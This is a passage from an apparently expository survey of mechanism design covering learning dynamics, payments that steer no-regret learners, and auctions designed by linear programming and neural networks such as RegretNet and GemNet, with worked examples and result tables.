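Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved a limit on how much players might gain by learning in a cleverer way than playing a best reply to the last round. They call a way of learning *uncoupled* if each player's adjustments depend on what everyone is doing and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. No uncoupled way of learning is sure to reach Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that have only one. The proof covers smooth adjustment rules that respond to the players' current strategies, whether or not players try to improve their payoffs.

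One of their examples has three players who each choose heads or tails. The first wants to differ from the second, the second from the third, and the third from the first. In the only equilibrium, all three toss fair coins. In a second game, the third player's payoffs are slightly different, and in the only equilibrium the first player chooses heads 51% of the time while the others still toss fair coins. A learning rule that always finds the equilibrium must let the first player stay at 51% in the second game. But the first player's payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also let that player stay at 51% in the original game, where the equilibrium is 50%.

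The same argument applies to the other two players. So near the equilibrium, no player tends to correct their own error while the others are playing correctly. Hart and Mas-Colell show that in this case errors in at least one direction must grow.

Despite the theorem, players who search at random can reach the desired equilibrium. Antonio Cabrales showed in 1999 that this eventually happens in Maskin's mechanism, including its integer game, if players have some chance of trying every message that would improve on their last one. Under the same kind of learning, players can drift away from the equilibrium of Abreu and Matsushima's mechanism, because they have other messages that give them the same payoff. Even when players have dominant strategies, they may not learn to use them. In the second-price auction's equilibrium with bids of 0 and 100, the bidder at 0 gains nothing from any other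 bid, so a learner has no reason to change.

The theorem concerns learning rules that must work for all games, but a mechanism designer chooses the game. Uncoupled learning does reach Nash equilibrium in some families of games, including those that players can solve by eliminating dominated strategies. A designer can therefore look for a mechanism that always produces a game from such a family.

### Making players move in the same direction

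In a *supermodular* game, each player wants to choose a higher number when the others do. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts proved in 1990 that many kinds of learners in such a game end up somewhere between its lowest and highest equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, they reach it. The result covers players who reply to the last round or to the average of all past rounds, and others who eventually drop strategies that keep doing badly.

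Chen (2002), in *A family of supermodular Nash mechanisms implementing Lindahl allocations*, used this result to design a mechanism for public goods. Each person names an addition to the total, as in Groves and Ledyard's mechanism, and estimates what the total will be. The other people's messages determine the person's price per unit. Each person also pays one fee that rises with the error in their own estimate and another that rises with the errors in everyone else's. The second fee gives people a reason to ask for more when the others expect a high total. In equilibrium all the estimates are correct and nobody pays either fee.

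To set the mechanism's two parameters, the designer needs to know how steeply people's values fall. Suppose there are three people, and the value of an extra unit falls by at most 1 with each unit bought. If the weight on other people's errors is 3, the parameter in the price rule has to lie between 8 and 9. The payments also may not match the cost of the good until people have learned the equilibrium.

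Mathevet (2010), in *Supermodular mechanism design*, extended the approach to players who know only their own types. His main example starts from the mechanism of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, in which honesty is a Bayesian equilibrium. Two people report how much they value a public good. If the first expects the second to exaggerate by some amount on average, she does best to understate by twice that amount. The second does best to exaggerate by as much as he expects the first to. Suppose the first exaggerates by 0.1 and the second is honest, and each then replies to the other's last report:

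| Round | First person's exaggeration | Second person's exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 |

The errors double every two rounds until the reports reach the limits set by the rules, and then the reports cycle forever. Mathevet found cycles with several other kinds of learning, and a longer memory didn't always prevent them.

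To fix this, he adds a term to a person's payment: *ρ* times that person's report times the amount by which the other's report exceeds its honest average. If the other person is honest, this term is zero on average, so honesty is still an equilibrium. But it rewards the first person for reporting a high value when the second does. With *ρ* = 2.5 in her payment, she exaggerates by half as much as she expects him to, instead of understating by twice as much. Errors then shrink toward zero. The same method works for a wide range of goals, and with three or more people the designer can often balance the payments as well.

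The reward can also be too strong. With *ρ* = 4, the first person would exaggerate by twice as much as she expects the second to, and he would copy her. The game is still supermodular, but any small exaggeration would grow until it reached the limit. Mathevet therefore looks for the weakest rewards that make the game supermodular, which keep its equilibria as close together as possible.

### Keeping reactions small

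Healy and Mathevet argue that the size of the players' reactions matters more than their direction. In one of their examples, two players choose numbers between −100 and 100, and each wants to choose twice the other's number. The game is supermodular and has equilibria at −100, 0 and 100. Milgrom and Roberts's theorem guarantees only that learners will end up between −100 and 100, which the rules require anyway. Healy and Mathevet also construct a public-goods mechanism with no limits on the numbers, in which players raise their requests when others do. In a simulation, four players who started a quarter of a unit from the equilibrium were hundreds of units away by the eighth round.

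Healy and Mathevet therefore propose *contractive* mechanisms, in which a change in everyone's messages always produces a smaller change in the best replies. A contractive game has exactly one equilibrium. They prove that players reach it if they keep replying to reasonably recent play, whether that is the last round or an average of several. The game with *s* = 0.5 is contractive, and so is the Groves-Ledyard example once *γ* exceeds 30, well below the 80 needed to make it supermodular.

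For quasilinear preferences, Healy and Mathevet construct a contractive mechanism that fully implements Lindahl allocations. Its payments balance in every round, so nobody has to cover a deficit while the players are learning. Each person sends two numbers, because they prove that no contractive mechanism can achieve Lindahl allocations with only one number per person. They also have to limit how flat people's preferences can be, because no mechanism can be contractive if preferences may be arbitrarily close to flat. Someone who barely cares whether the group buys 5 units or 50 may react strongly to a tiny change in price.

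### Tolls that follow the traffic

In *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, William Sandholm (2002) describes a road-pricing mechanism in which the planner puts a price on each route and lets drivers adjust to it. Drivers don't have to report anything.

Suppose 60 drivers can take a bridge or a ring road. The ring road always takes 60 minutes, while the bridge takes as many minutes as it has drivers. Without a toll, drivers switch to the bridge until it also takes 60 minutes, and nobody benefits from having it. The average journey would be shortest, at 45 minutes, with 30 drivers on each road. Each extra driver on the bridge delays every other driver there by a minute, so the planner charges a toll worth one minute for each driver now on the bridge. With 20 drivers on the bridge, the travel time and toll together amount to 40 minutes, so more drivers switch to the bridge,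 while with 40 drivers they amount to 80 minutes, so some leave. From any starting point, traffic moves towards 30 drivers on each road.

This works for any reasonable process in which drivers gradually move to better routes. The toll makes each driver's gain from switching equal to the total gain for all drivers, so every switch that helps a driver also reduces total travel time. If total travel time has only one low point, as it does here, the drivers must end up there. The planner needs to know how much delay an extra driver causes in the current traffic, but not who the drivers are or where they want to go. For drivers on the bridge, the trip and the toll together are still equivalent to 60 minutes of travel, so they benefit only if the planner returns or spends the money.

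*Evolutionary Implementation in Aggregative Games* (Lahkar and Mukherjee, 2020) extends the method to other situations in which each person's payoff depends on their own action and a population-wide total. Healy and Mathevet point out that payments usually can't create this match between private and total gains when people want different amounts of both private and public goods.

### Learning from regret

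Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility result applies to Nash equilibrium, but uncoupled learners can reach a *correlated equilibrium*. This is a joint distribution of play in which nobody gains by departing from the action drawn for them. For example, a traffic light determines which of two drivers goes and which stops, and neither gains by ignoring the signal if the other obeys it. Players don't need an actual signal, because their shared history of play can coordinate them.

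In 2000 Hart and Mas-Colell described a simple rule with this property, called *regret matching*. A player calculates how much better each alternative would have done in all the past rounds in which the player used the current action. The player then switches to an alternative with a probability proportional to this regret, or keeps the current action if no alternative would have done better. If everyone does this, the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria. The players may never settle on a Nash equilibrium, but if every correlated equilibrium gives the designer's outcome, the share of rounds with any other outcome shrinks to zero.

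Banerjee and colleagues designed their finite mechanism, with its descriptions, proposals and fines, to meet this condition. The proof that no correlated equilibrium gives a wrong outcome has three steps:

- *A wrong proposal always meets a challenge.* Maskin monotonicity ensures that some player would gain by challenging it. An honest description of oneself makes that challenge and never costs anything, so the challenge is certain.
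- *Nobody makes a proposal that someone else will challenge.* The fine for being challenged makes it better to propose the true state.
- *Nobody makes a proposal that only their own description contradicts.* In this case, a tiny fine gives the other players a reason to describe that player correctly. Their descriptions then trigger a large fine for the false proposal.

Each step shows that some message a player might send is worse than another, given what the others might be sending at the same time. The argument doesn't require the players to choose independently, so a shared history can't sustain a bad outcome.

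Banerjee and colleagues simulated a buyer and a seller. The good is worth 12 or 20 to the buyer and costs the seller 2 or 8. The two should always trade, at a price of 6 if the value is 12 and the cost is 2, and at 10 otherwise. Suppose the seller's cost is 8 but both players propose that it is 2 and that the buyer's value is 12. The seller would lose 2 by selling at 6. If she challenges the proposal, she can sell half the good for 3 and lose only 1. If her cost were 2, she would earn 4 from the normal sale and only 2 from the challenge, so she wouldn't challenge.

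In the simulation, the buyer's value was 12 and the seller's cost was 8, and both players began by choosing messages at random. They converged on truthful messages in about 200 rounds. Two rival mechanisms took about 2,500 and 5,000 rounds and imposed much larger fines while the players were learning. This comparison covers only one of the four possible states. The regret formula given for the simulation differs from the rule in the theorem, because it compares past play only with sending one fixed message in every round. That simpler rule doesn't in general lead to correlated equilibrium, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why the simulated players converged.

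The theorem assumes that the players know the state. Learners need less knowledge, since they only have to work out what they would have earned by sending other messages. However, the state has to stay the same while they learn, and they pay real fines in the meantime. Learning might suit two firms that trade every day, but not a couple dividing a house.

### Paying learners to change equilibrium

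A designer who can't replace the rules may still be able to pay the players to leave a bad equilibrium. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches a repeated game and can pay the players but not fine them. The paper assumes only that the players are *no-regret learners*, meaning that the average amount per round they could have gained by playing some other fixed strategy throughout shrinks to zero as the game continues.

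In the colour game, suppose both players have settled on blue, which pays them 240 each, and the mediator wants red, which would pay them 480. The mediator promises 250 to anyone who chooses red while the other chooses blue. Red is now better by at least 10 whatever the other player does, so each time a player chooses blue, that player's regret grows by at least 10. A player whose total regret is at most *R* can therefore choose blue in at most *R*/10 rounds, and the mediator pays only in rounds where one player chooses blue. For standard learning algorithms, *R* grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the number of rounds roughly doubles the limit on total payments and halves the limit on the average payment per round.

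If a player in equilibrium is indifferent between the target action and another action, the mediator must also pay a small bonus for the target action in every round. A smaller bonus costs less per round, but players respond to it more slowly. Zhang and colleagues show that after *T* rounds, both the average payment and the players' average distance from the equilibrium can fall in proportion to *T*^(−1/4). Ignoring constants that depend on the game, this is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million.

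The average payment per round can shrink to zero, but the total can't stay within a fixed budget. If the mediator can spend only 1,000 in total, players who always choose blue miss out on at most 1,000. Averaged over enough rounds, this loss is close to zero, so they still count as no-regret learners.

Steering is harder in games with several stages, because the mediator may see only the moves players make and not what they would have done at points the game never reached. Zhang and colleagues prove that steering can then fail if the payment per round has a fixed limit. If the limit can grow with the number of rounds, steering works again, but the rate drops to *T*^(−1/8), so it takes 100 million rounds instead of 10,000 to reach 0.1. Steering players to an equilibrium in which they randomize can also require the mediator to recommend actions to them.

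The mediator in the colour game had to know the payoffs to choose a promise of 250. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to discover the payoffs. Suppose a worker values task A at 5 and task B at 3. A learner's choices depend on earlier payments as well as the current one, so an employer who raises the payment for B until the worker switches may learn little from the moment of switching. Instead, the employer keeps adjusting the payments to make the worker's total reward as low as possible, while the worker tries to make it high. On average, the payments settle where B pays 2 more than A and the worker is indifferent, which reveals the difference in value. With several players, the mediator uses private signals to study them one at a time.

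A mediator who starts out knowing nothing about the players' values can then, in the long run, steer them almost as well as one who knows the game. The number of rounds this takes grows as a power of the number of combinations of actions, which is already more than a million for twenty players with two actions each. The players' values also have to stay the same throughout.

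## Auctions found by linear programming and neural networks

Myerson's formula gives the most profitable auction for a single object, but nobody has a formula for two bidders and two objects, even when every value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. According to *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026), the only exact strategy-proof solution with several bidders and several objects covers cases where each value has two possible levels. A designer who can't derive the rules can have a computer search for them, an approach called *automated mechanism design*.

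### Writing the problem as a linear program

In *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm (2002) proposed computing a new mechanism for each problem. The designer lists the possible outcomes, each player's possible types and their probabilities, how much each type values each outcome, and a goal to maximize. Because of the revelation principle, the computer needs to search only direct mechanisms in which honesty is an equilibrium. The mechanism has to work only for the listed types, so it can sometimes avoid the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which concerns rules that must work for every possible ranking. But the computer has to start again for each new problem.

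With two players, the unknowns are the probabilities *q*(*o* | *i*, *j*) of choosing outcome *o* when the first player reports type *i* and the second reports type *j*. Honesty is a dominant strategy for the first player if

Σₒ *q*(*o* | *i*, *j*) *u*₁(*i*, *o*) ≥ Σₒ *q*(*o* | *i*′, *j*) *u*₁(*i*, *o*) for all *i*, *i*′ and *j*,

where *u*₁(*i*, *o*) is the value of outcome *o* to a first player of type *i*. The left side is what that player expects from honesty, and the right side is what he or she expects from claiming to be type *i*′. The second player has matching conditions. The conditions and the goal only multiply the unknowns by fixed numbers and add them up, so this is a *linear program*, a kind of problem that standard software can solve.

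In one of Conitzer and Sandholm's examples, the first player has two equally likely types, the second has only one, and the goal is the highest total value:

| | Outcome *a* | Outcome *b* | Outcome *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player, type 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| First player, type 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Second player | 0 | 0 | 4 |

If the designer knew the type, the best choices would be *c* for type 1 and *a* for type 2, for an average total of 6. But type 1 gets nothing from *c* and would claim to be type 2 to get *a*. Without lotteries, the designer's best option is *b* for type 1 and *a* for type 2, for an average of 5. With lotteries, the designer can toss a coin between *b* and *c* for anyone who reports type 1. Type 1 then expects 1 from reporting honestly, the same as from lying, and the average rises to 5.5.

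Allowing lotteries also makes the design problem easier to solve by computer. For any fixed number of players, the time to solve the linear program grows only as a power of the number of types and outcomes. If the designer rules out lotteries, every probability must be 0 or 1, and the problem becomes *NP-complete*, which means no known method solves every case efficiently. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-complete even when there are two players and the designer only wants to maximize total value.

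Even with lotteries, the program quickly becomes too large for an auction. If each of *n* bidders may place any of *k* values on each of *m* items, there are *k*^(*nm*) combinations of values, and the program needs separate probabilities and payments for each one. With five values per item, the numbers are:

| Bidders | Items | Combinations of values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 625 |
| 2 | 3 | 15,625 |
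| 3 | 3 | about 2 million |
| 5 | 10 | about 10³⁵ |

Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, solved the second case with a linear program that had about 100,000 unknowns and 4 million conditions and took 69 hours. The grid of five values per item was also too coarse. When they applied the result to values anywhere between 0 and 1 by rounding each bid, some honest bidders paid more than their items were worth to them. With a finer grid, the program didn't finish within a week.

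### How RegretNet works

Dütting and colleagues replaced the giant table with two neural networks, which they called RegretNet. Both networks take all the bids as input. For each item, the first outputs the probability that each bidder gets it and the probability that it stays unsold. The second outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder. The bidder pays that fraction of the expected value of what they will receive, calculated from their own bid. An honest bidder therefore never expects to lose by taking part.

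Nothing in this design makes honesty optimal, so the training has to encourage it. It repeats these steps over a sample of 640,000 combinations of values:

- *Search for lies.* For each bidder and each combination of values, the program starts from some false bid and adjusts it in 25 small steps, each in the direction that most increases the bidder's profit.
- *Measure the gain.* The difference between the profit from this lie and the profit from honesty is an estimate of the bidder's *ex-post regret*, the most he or she could gain by misreporting, given the others' bids.
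- *Change the rules.* The program adjusts both networks to increase revenue minus a penalty for regret.
- *Raise the penalty.* If regret persists, its weight in the penalty goes up.

With *r*ᵢ for bidder *i*'s average regret, the program maximizes

revenue − Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ*r*ᵢ − (*ρ*/2)(Σᵢ *r*ᵢ)².

The weights *λ*ᵢ rise during training by *ρ* times the remaining regret. Ex-post regret concerns a single auction, unlike the regret in no-regret learning. A mechanism is strategy-proof only if its ex-post regret is zero for every combination of values.

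RegretNet took about 9 hours on the problem that took the linear program 69 hours. Dütting and colleagues also trained it for five bidders and ten items, and the resulting auction earned more revenue than selling each item in its own Myerson auction or selling all ten as a bundle.

### A test with a known answer

Economists do know the best way to sell two items to a single bidder whose values for them are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The seller should offer either item for 2/3 and the pair for (4 − √2)/3, or about 0.862. A third of bidders then buy nothing, about 13% buy one item and about 54% buy both. The discount on the pair raises revenue compared with simpler offers:

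| Offer | Average revenue |
|---|---|
| each item at 1/2 | 0.500 |
| only the pair, at 0.816 | 0.544 |
| either item at 2/3, the pair at 0.862 | 0.549 |

RegretNet earned 0.554, more than the optimum. Dütting and colleagues explain that this is possible because its regret, though less than 0.001, was not zero. The optimum is the most a strategy-proof mechanism can earn, and RegretNet is not quite strategy-proof. Its revenue figure also assumes that everyone bids honestly, even bidders who would gain by lying.

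A simpler case shows how this inflates revenue. A seller with one item and one buyer, whose value is uniform between 0 and 1, can earn at most 0.25 on average, by setting a price of 0.50. Suppose the seller instead charges 0.50 if the buyer reports a value between 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.51 if the buyer reports more. If the buyer is honest, expected revenue is 0.254. But a buyer with a value above 0.6 can save 0.01 by reporting 0.55, and if such buyers always do so, expected revenue falls back to 0.25.

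In this example the extra revenue equals the average regret, but it can be much larger than the regret. Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020), in *Auction learning as a two-player game*, proved that if a mechanism for one bidder has revenue *P* and regret *R*, some mechanism with no regret earns (√*P* − √*R*)². The seller constructs it by cutting every price by the same percentage and letting the bidder choose any outcome the original mechanism could have given for any report. The discount is largest on the expensive options, so it limits how many bidders switch to cheaper ones.

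*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured revenue of 0.553 and regret of 0.00023 for RegretNet in the two-item test. The formula guarantees only 0.531 without regret, so as much as 0.022 of the measured revenue could be more than any strategy-proof mechanism could earn. The actual excess over the optimum is about 0.004, more than fifteen times the regret. A small regret is therefore weak evidence that a learned auction's revenue is achievable with honest bidders.

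### Letting bidders choose from a menu

Dütting and colleagues also built a network for a single bidder, RochetNet, in which honesty is exactly optimal. Its parameters describe a menu of up to 1,000 options, each with a price and a probability of getting each item. The mechanism gives the bidder the option that is best according to the reported values, or nothing if every option would mean a loss. A lie can only change which option the bidder gets, so it can't help. Training therefore doesn't have to search for lies, and it took less than ten minutes. In the two-item test, RochetNet's revenue was within about 0.001 of the optimum.

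Menus also work with several bidders, as long as each bidder's menu depends only on the other bidders' bids. A second-price auction, for example, offers each bidder the object at the highest rival bid. Every strategy-proof mechanism can be described this way. The difficulty is that two bidders may choose the same item.

Suppose a learned auction offers each of two bidders an item at half the other's bid. If they honestly bid 10 and 8, the first can buy at 4 and the second at 5, and both want to. If a coin toss decided who got the item, bidders would have a reason to lie. The first could bid 17 instead of 10, which would raise the second's price to 8.5. The second would no longer want to buy, and the first would be certain to get the item, still at 4.

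*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) solves this problem by changing prices after training. In the example, the designer could leave the first bidder's menu unchanged and charge the second bidder twice the first one's bid. The first bidder then buys only if his or her value is more than half the second's, and the second buys only if the first's value is less than half the second's, so they never both buy. Each price still depends only on the other person's bid.

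GemNet's networks produce menus with many options, and the training penalizes menus that lead to conflicts. For each point on a grid of possible values, a second program then works out which items the other bidders would choose and makes the smallest price changes that leave some available option more attractive than every conflicting one. To cover values between the grid points, it adds a safety margin based on how quickly the menus can change. A solution always exists, because the program could make every option so expensive that the bidder would buy nothing.

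GemNet's auctions are exactly strategy-proof. Wang and colleagues tested GemNet with up to eight bidders and ten items, and its revenue was slightly below RegretNet's. Part of this gap may be revenue that RegretNet could earn only if bidders told the truth even when lying would profit them.

*Differentiable Economics for Randomized Affine Maximizer Auctions* (Curry, Sandholm and Dickerson, 2022) uses another way to guarantee honest bidding. It keeps the VCG formula but lets a computer choose a weight for each bidder, a bonus for each outcome and the lotteries on offer. Each bidder pays for the loss they cause in the weighted total. The formula excludes some good designs, and GemNet earned more than auctions of this type in all of Wang and colleagues' tests. In a test with three bidders and three items, one such auction sometimes gave a bidder an item they valued at zero.

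### Searching harder for lies

RegretNet-style auctions are only as good as the search for profitable lies. If the search finds a lie that gains 0.01, the true regret in that case is at least 0.01. If it finds nothing, a profitable lie may still exist, because the search can stop at a local maximum. Checking every lie is impossible in large auctions, since with 1,000 possible bids on each of ten items, a bidder has 10³⁰ possible reports.

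You and colleagues examined how much the result depends on the search. Besides RegretNet, they tested ALGnet, the design of Rahme and colleagues, and RegretFormer, which Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention*. RegretFormer uses attention, the method by which language models relate words to one another, to relate bidders and items. The researchers who built these auctions had used very different searches. RegretNet's tried 1,000 random starting points for each bidder, while RegretFormer's tried only one. You and colleagues applied each search to each auction, with three bidders and ten items, and then added a search of their own:

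| Auction | Regret with its own search | With RegretNet's search | With ALGnet's search | With the new search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| ALGnet | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| RegretFormer | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.144 | 0.366 |

RegretFormer's regret was 28 times as high under ALGnet's search, which takes much smaller steps, and about 70 times as high under the new one. RegretFormer had seemed the most profitable of the three, with revenue of 6.18 against about 5.55 for the others, but that lead means little if its bidders can gain so much by lying. The new search confirmed RegretNet's own regret figure.

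The new search first finds the best lie about each item separately, keeping the bids on the other items truthful. For ten items, this takes 10,000 trials instead of 10³⁰. It then uses these lies, alone and in combination, as starting points for the hill climb. The gain from the best single-item lie is also a lower bound on the true regret. ALGnet's original regret estimate was below this bound, so the original search must have missed profitable lies. In small auctions, where You and colleagues could check every bid on a fine grid, the new search came within about 0.00001 of the true regret. In larger auctions, it may still miss the best lies, so even 0.366 may be too low.

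### An upper limit on revenue

A strategy-proof auction such as GemNet shows that a certain revenue is possible, but not how much more a better auction could earn. Jiang and colleagues therefore compute an upper limit on the revenue of any strategy-proof auction.

The method works by adding up the conditions for honesty so that the payments cancel. Suppose one buyer values an item at 1 or 2, with equal probability. Write *x*₁ and *x*₂ for the probabilities of getting the item after each report, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the payments. A buyer with a value of 1 takes part only if *p*₁ ≤ *x*₁. A buyer with a value of 2 is honest only if 2*x*₂ − *p*₂ ≥ 2*x*₁ − *p*₁, so *p*₂ can be at most 2*x*₂ − 2*x*₁ + *p*₁. Average revenue is therefore

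(*p*₁ + *p*₂)/2 ≤ *x*₂ − *x*₁ + *p*₁ ≤ *x*₂ ≤ 1.

No mechanism can earn more than 1, and a fixed price of 1 earns exactly that, so it is optimal.

In a larger problem, the designer has to give each condition a weight, and any weights that make the payments cancel produce a valid limit. Jiang and colleagues train a neural network to find weights that make the limit as low as possible. They built the network so that the payments always cancel, apart from rounding error. Poor training can therefore make the limit too high to be useful, but not wrong. In RegretNet, by contrast, poor training can leave profitable lies undetected.

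The calculation uses a grid of values, but for uniform values Jiang and colleagues prove that the limit also holds between the grid points. In the test with one bidder and two items, they obtained a limit of 0.552, close to the true optimum of 0.549. For several bidders and two items, they found:

| Bidders | GemNet's revenue | Upper limit | Largest possible shortfall | RegretNet's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
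| 2 | 0.876 | 0.892 | 1.8% | 0.908 |
| 3 | 1.079 | 1.120 | 3.7% | 1.111 |

GemNet is therefore close to optimal in both cases. With two bidders, RegretNet earns more than any strategy-proof auction could. With three, its revenue is below the limit, so it remains unclear whether a strategy-proof auction could earn as much. The two-bidder excess depends on how RegretNet was trained, since Dütting and colleagues reported a revenue of 0.878, which is below the limit and almost the same as GemNet's. They had argued that regret was unlikely to explain RegretNet's advantage over earlier computed auctions, which earned about 0.86. GemNet's result supports their argument because it earns nearly as much with no regret.

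These limits cover only two or three bidders and two items, far fewer than the eight bidders and ten items in GemNet's largest tests. The method still has to go through every combination of values on a grid. With 50 values per item, two bidders and two items give more than 6 million combinations. An ordinary linear program, by comparison, had failed at 12 values per item. For non-uniform distributions, the limits that Jiang and colleagues report apply only to the grid version of the problem.

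### Looking inside a trained auction

A menu is easy to inspect because it lists what a bidder can get and at what price. RegretNet and similar auctions are collections of numerical weights, and neither a bidder nor a regulator can read the rules from them. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied one such trained auction, CITransNet, with two bidders and five items. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the auction network's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a list of 512. Replacing the original activity with this reconstruction hardly changed who won or what they paid.

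Kong and colleagues then strengthened or weakened one feature at a time. For 165 of the 512, this moved an outcome such as revenue or a bidder's profit steadily in the direction they had predicted. Strengthening 26 of these features clearly increased the regret that a search could find, and strengthening 17 reduced it. In a separate single-item auction, they compared the network with Myerson's optimal auction. One feature was almost always more active where Myerson's auction sells the item than where it doesn't. Doubling this feature's strength moved the outcomes very slightly closer to Myerson's.

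The features are harder to interpret. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second copy used the description to predict when the feature would be active. On a test where about half the cases were active, 63% of its "active" predictions were correct, so the descriptions are somewhat informative but often wrong. The work may help engineers find which parts of a network give bidders reasons to lie, but it can't show that an auction is strategy-proof, because it measures regret with the same kind of incomplete search.

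### Different values and dishonest bidders

To use any of these programs, the designer needs to know how the bidders' values are distributed. If the values are much lower than the designer expects, even the best menu may sell nothing, like Myerson's auction with a reserve price that is too high.

Bidders in RochetNet and GemNet have no reason to lie even when the designer has the distribution wrong. RegretNet doesn't guarantee this, because its training reduces average regret only for the values in the sample. Dütting and colleagues prove that, with enough data, low regret in the sample implies low regret for new bidders, but only if the new bidders' values come from the same distribution. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists a change in the distribution among the typical reasons that auctions trained with regret penalties fail.

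The revenue figures also assume honest bidding, and the tests used simulated values instead of real bidders. Ex-post regret measures the most a bidder who knows the others' bids could gain by lying, so a bidder who has to guess them would usually gain less. But Conitzer and Sandholm warned in 2002 that software would make strategic misreporting more common, because once an expert writes a program for it, anyone can copy it. The search by You and colleagues found its best lies with access to the auction's internal workings, but bidders who take part in the same auction many times could look for profitable lies by trial and error.

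## Learned incentives for players who adapt to them

In GemNet's auctions, bidders can do no better than report their values, so the designer knows how they will respond. Most incentives leave people more choice. Suppose a worker earns 10 an hour, and working *h* hours costs the worker *h*²/2 in effort. Without a tax, the worker's best choice is to work 10 hours and earn 100. At a tax rate of *t*, the worker chooses 10(1 − *t*) hours, so the rate that collects the most is 50%, which collects 25. A designer who treated the original 10 hours as fixed would set a rate of 100%, expecting to collect 100, and would collect nothing.

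This calculation has two levels. An inner step works out how the worker responds to a given rate, and an outer step searches for the rate with the best result. If there are several players who also respond to each other, the inner step has to find an equilibrium. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, state the general problem in roughly this form:

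choose *r* to minimize the average of *L*(*r*, *σ*, *c*), where *σ* is an equilibrium of the game *G*(*r*, *c*).

Here *r* is whatever the designer controls, *c* is the particular problem, such as the workers' costs, and *L* is the designer's loss. Each change to *r* creates a new game, which the program has to solve. If that game has several equilibria, the loss depends on which one the players reach.

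### Deep Incentive Design

Thoma and colleagues use a *differentiable equilibrium block*, a neural network that has already learned to turn a game's payoff table into an equilibrium. "Differentiable" means that the program can also calculate how the equilibrium would shift if any payoff changed slightly. Training then repeats four steps:

- A second network, the *mechanism generator*, reads a problem and proposes payments or taxes.
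- The block predicts the equilibrium of the resulting game.
- The program measures the designer's loss in that equilibrium.
- Working backward through the block, the program calculates how each payment affected the loss and adjusts the generator. The block stays fixed.

After training, the generator can solve a new problem of the same kind without another search. Thoma and colleagues trained a separate generator for each of three tasks, using two-player games with up to 16 actions per player.

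The method uses correlated equilibria instead of Nash equilibria, because a small change in payments can make some Nash equilibria vanish and others appear elsewhere. Correlated equilibria are easier to handle, since any average of two is also a correlated equilibrium. The block picks the one with the highest *entropy*, −Σ *σ*(*a*) log *σ*(*a*). This equilibrium is unique and spreads probability over the combinations of actions *a* as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. To make it change smoothly with the payoffs, the block tolerates distributions from which a player could gain up to 0.01 by deviating.

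In the colour game, two players get 480 each if both choose red and 240 each if both choose blue. Ignoring the small tolerance, in the highest-entropy correlated equilibrium both choose red 26% of the time, both choose blue 37% of the time, and they choose different colours 37% of the time. Each player gets about 214 on average, less than if they always matched on either colour. Thoma and colleagues argue that selecting the highest-entropy equilibrium is never the most optimistic choice for the designer. But it isn't the worst case either, and real players may both choose red.

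The first of the three tasks is contract design. Like the employer with two workers, a principal sees only the outcome of two agents' work and promises each agent a payment that depends on it. The second is scheduling, where two players each send a job to a machine and the designer uses taxes to get all the work finished sooner. Suppose each job takes 1 minute on a fast machine and 1.6 on a slow one. If both players use the fast machine and a coin toss decides whose job runs first, each waits 1.5 minutes on average. Neither gains by moving to the slow machine, so the work takes 2 minutes. If the designer charges one player slightly more than 0.1 for sharing, that player moves and the work is done in 1.6 minutes. The third task is the inverse equilibrium problem, where the designer is given a pattern of play and must find a game that has it as an equilibrium.

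Thoma and colleagues measured each result twice, with the equilibrium that the block predicted and with one from an exact solver:

| Task and measure | Equilibrium | Block's prediction | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: principal's gain | correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Scheduling: time saved | correlated | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| | coarse correlated | 0.21 | 0.05 |
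| Inverse problem: distance from target | correlated | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| | coarse correlated | 0.04 | 0.07 |

In a *coarse* correlated equilibrium, a player has to decide whether to deviate before seeing the action drawn for them. For the inverse problem, lower scores are better, and a game whose equilibrium is completely even play would score 0.40.

Every result is better than doing nothing, but worse under the exact solver. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the generator exploits the block's errors by finding payments for which the block wrongly predicts good behaviour. With exact correlated equilibria, only 52% of the contracts were at least as good for the principal as paying nothing. A local search that started from the generator's contracts raised the average gain from 0.05 to 0.29, which shows that much better contracts were nearby. Thoma and colleagues suggest continuing to train the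 block on the games the generator produces. The method also needs a payoff for every combination of actions, which limits it to a few players.

### Taxes for simulated workers

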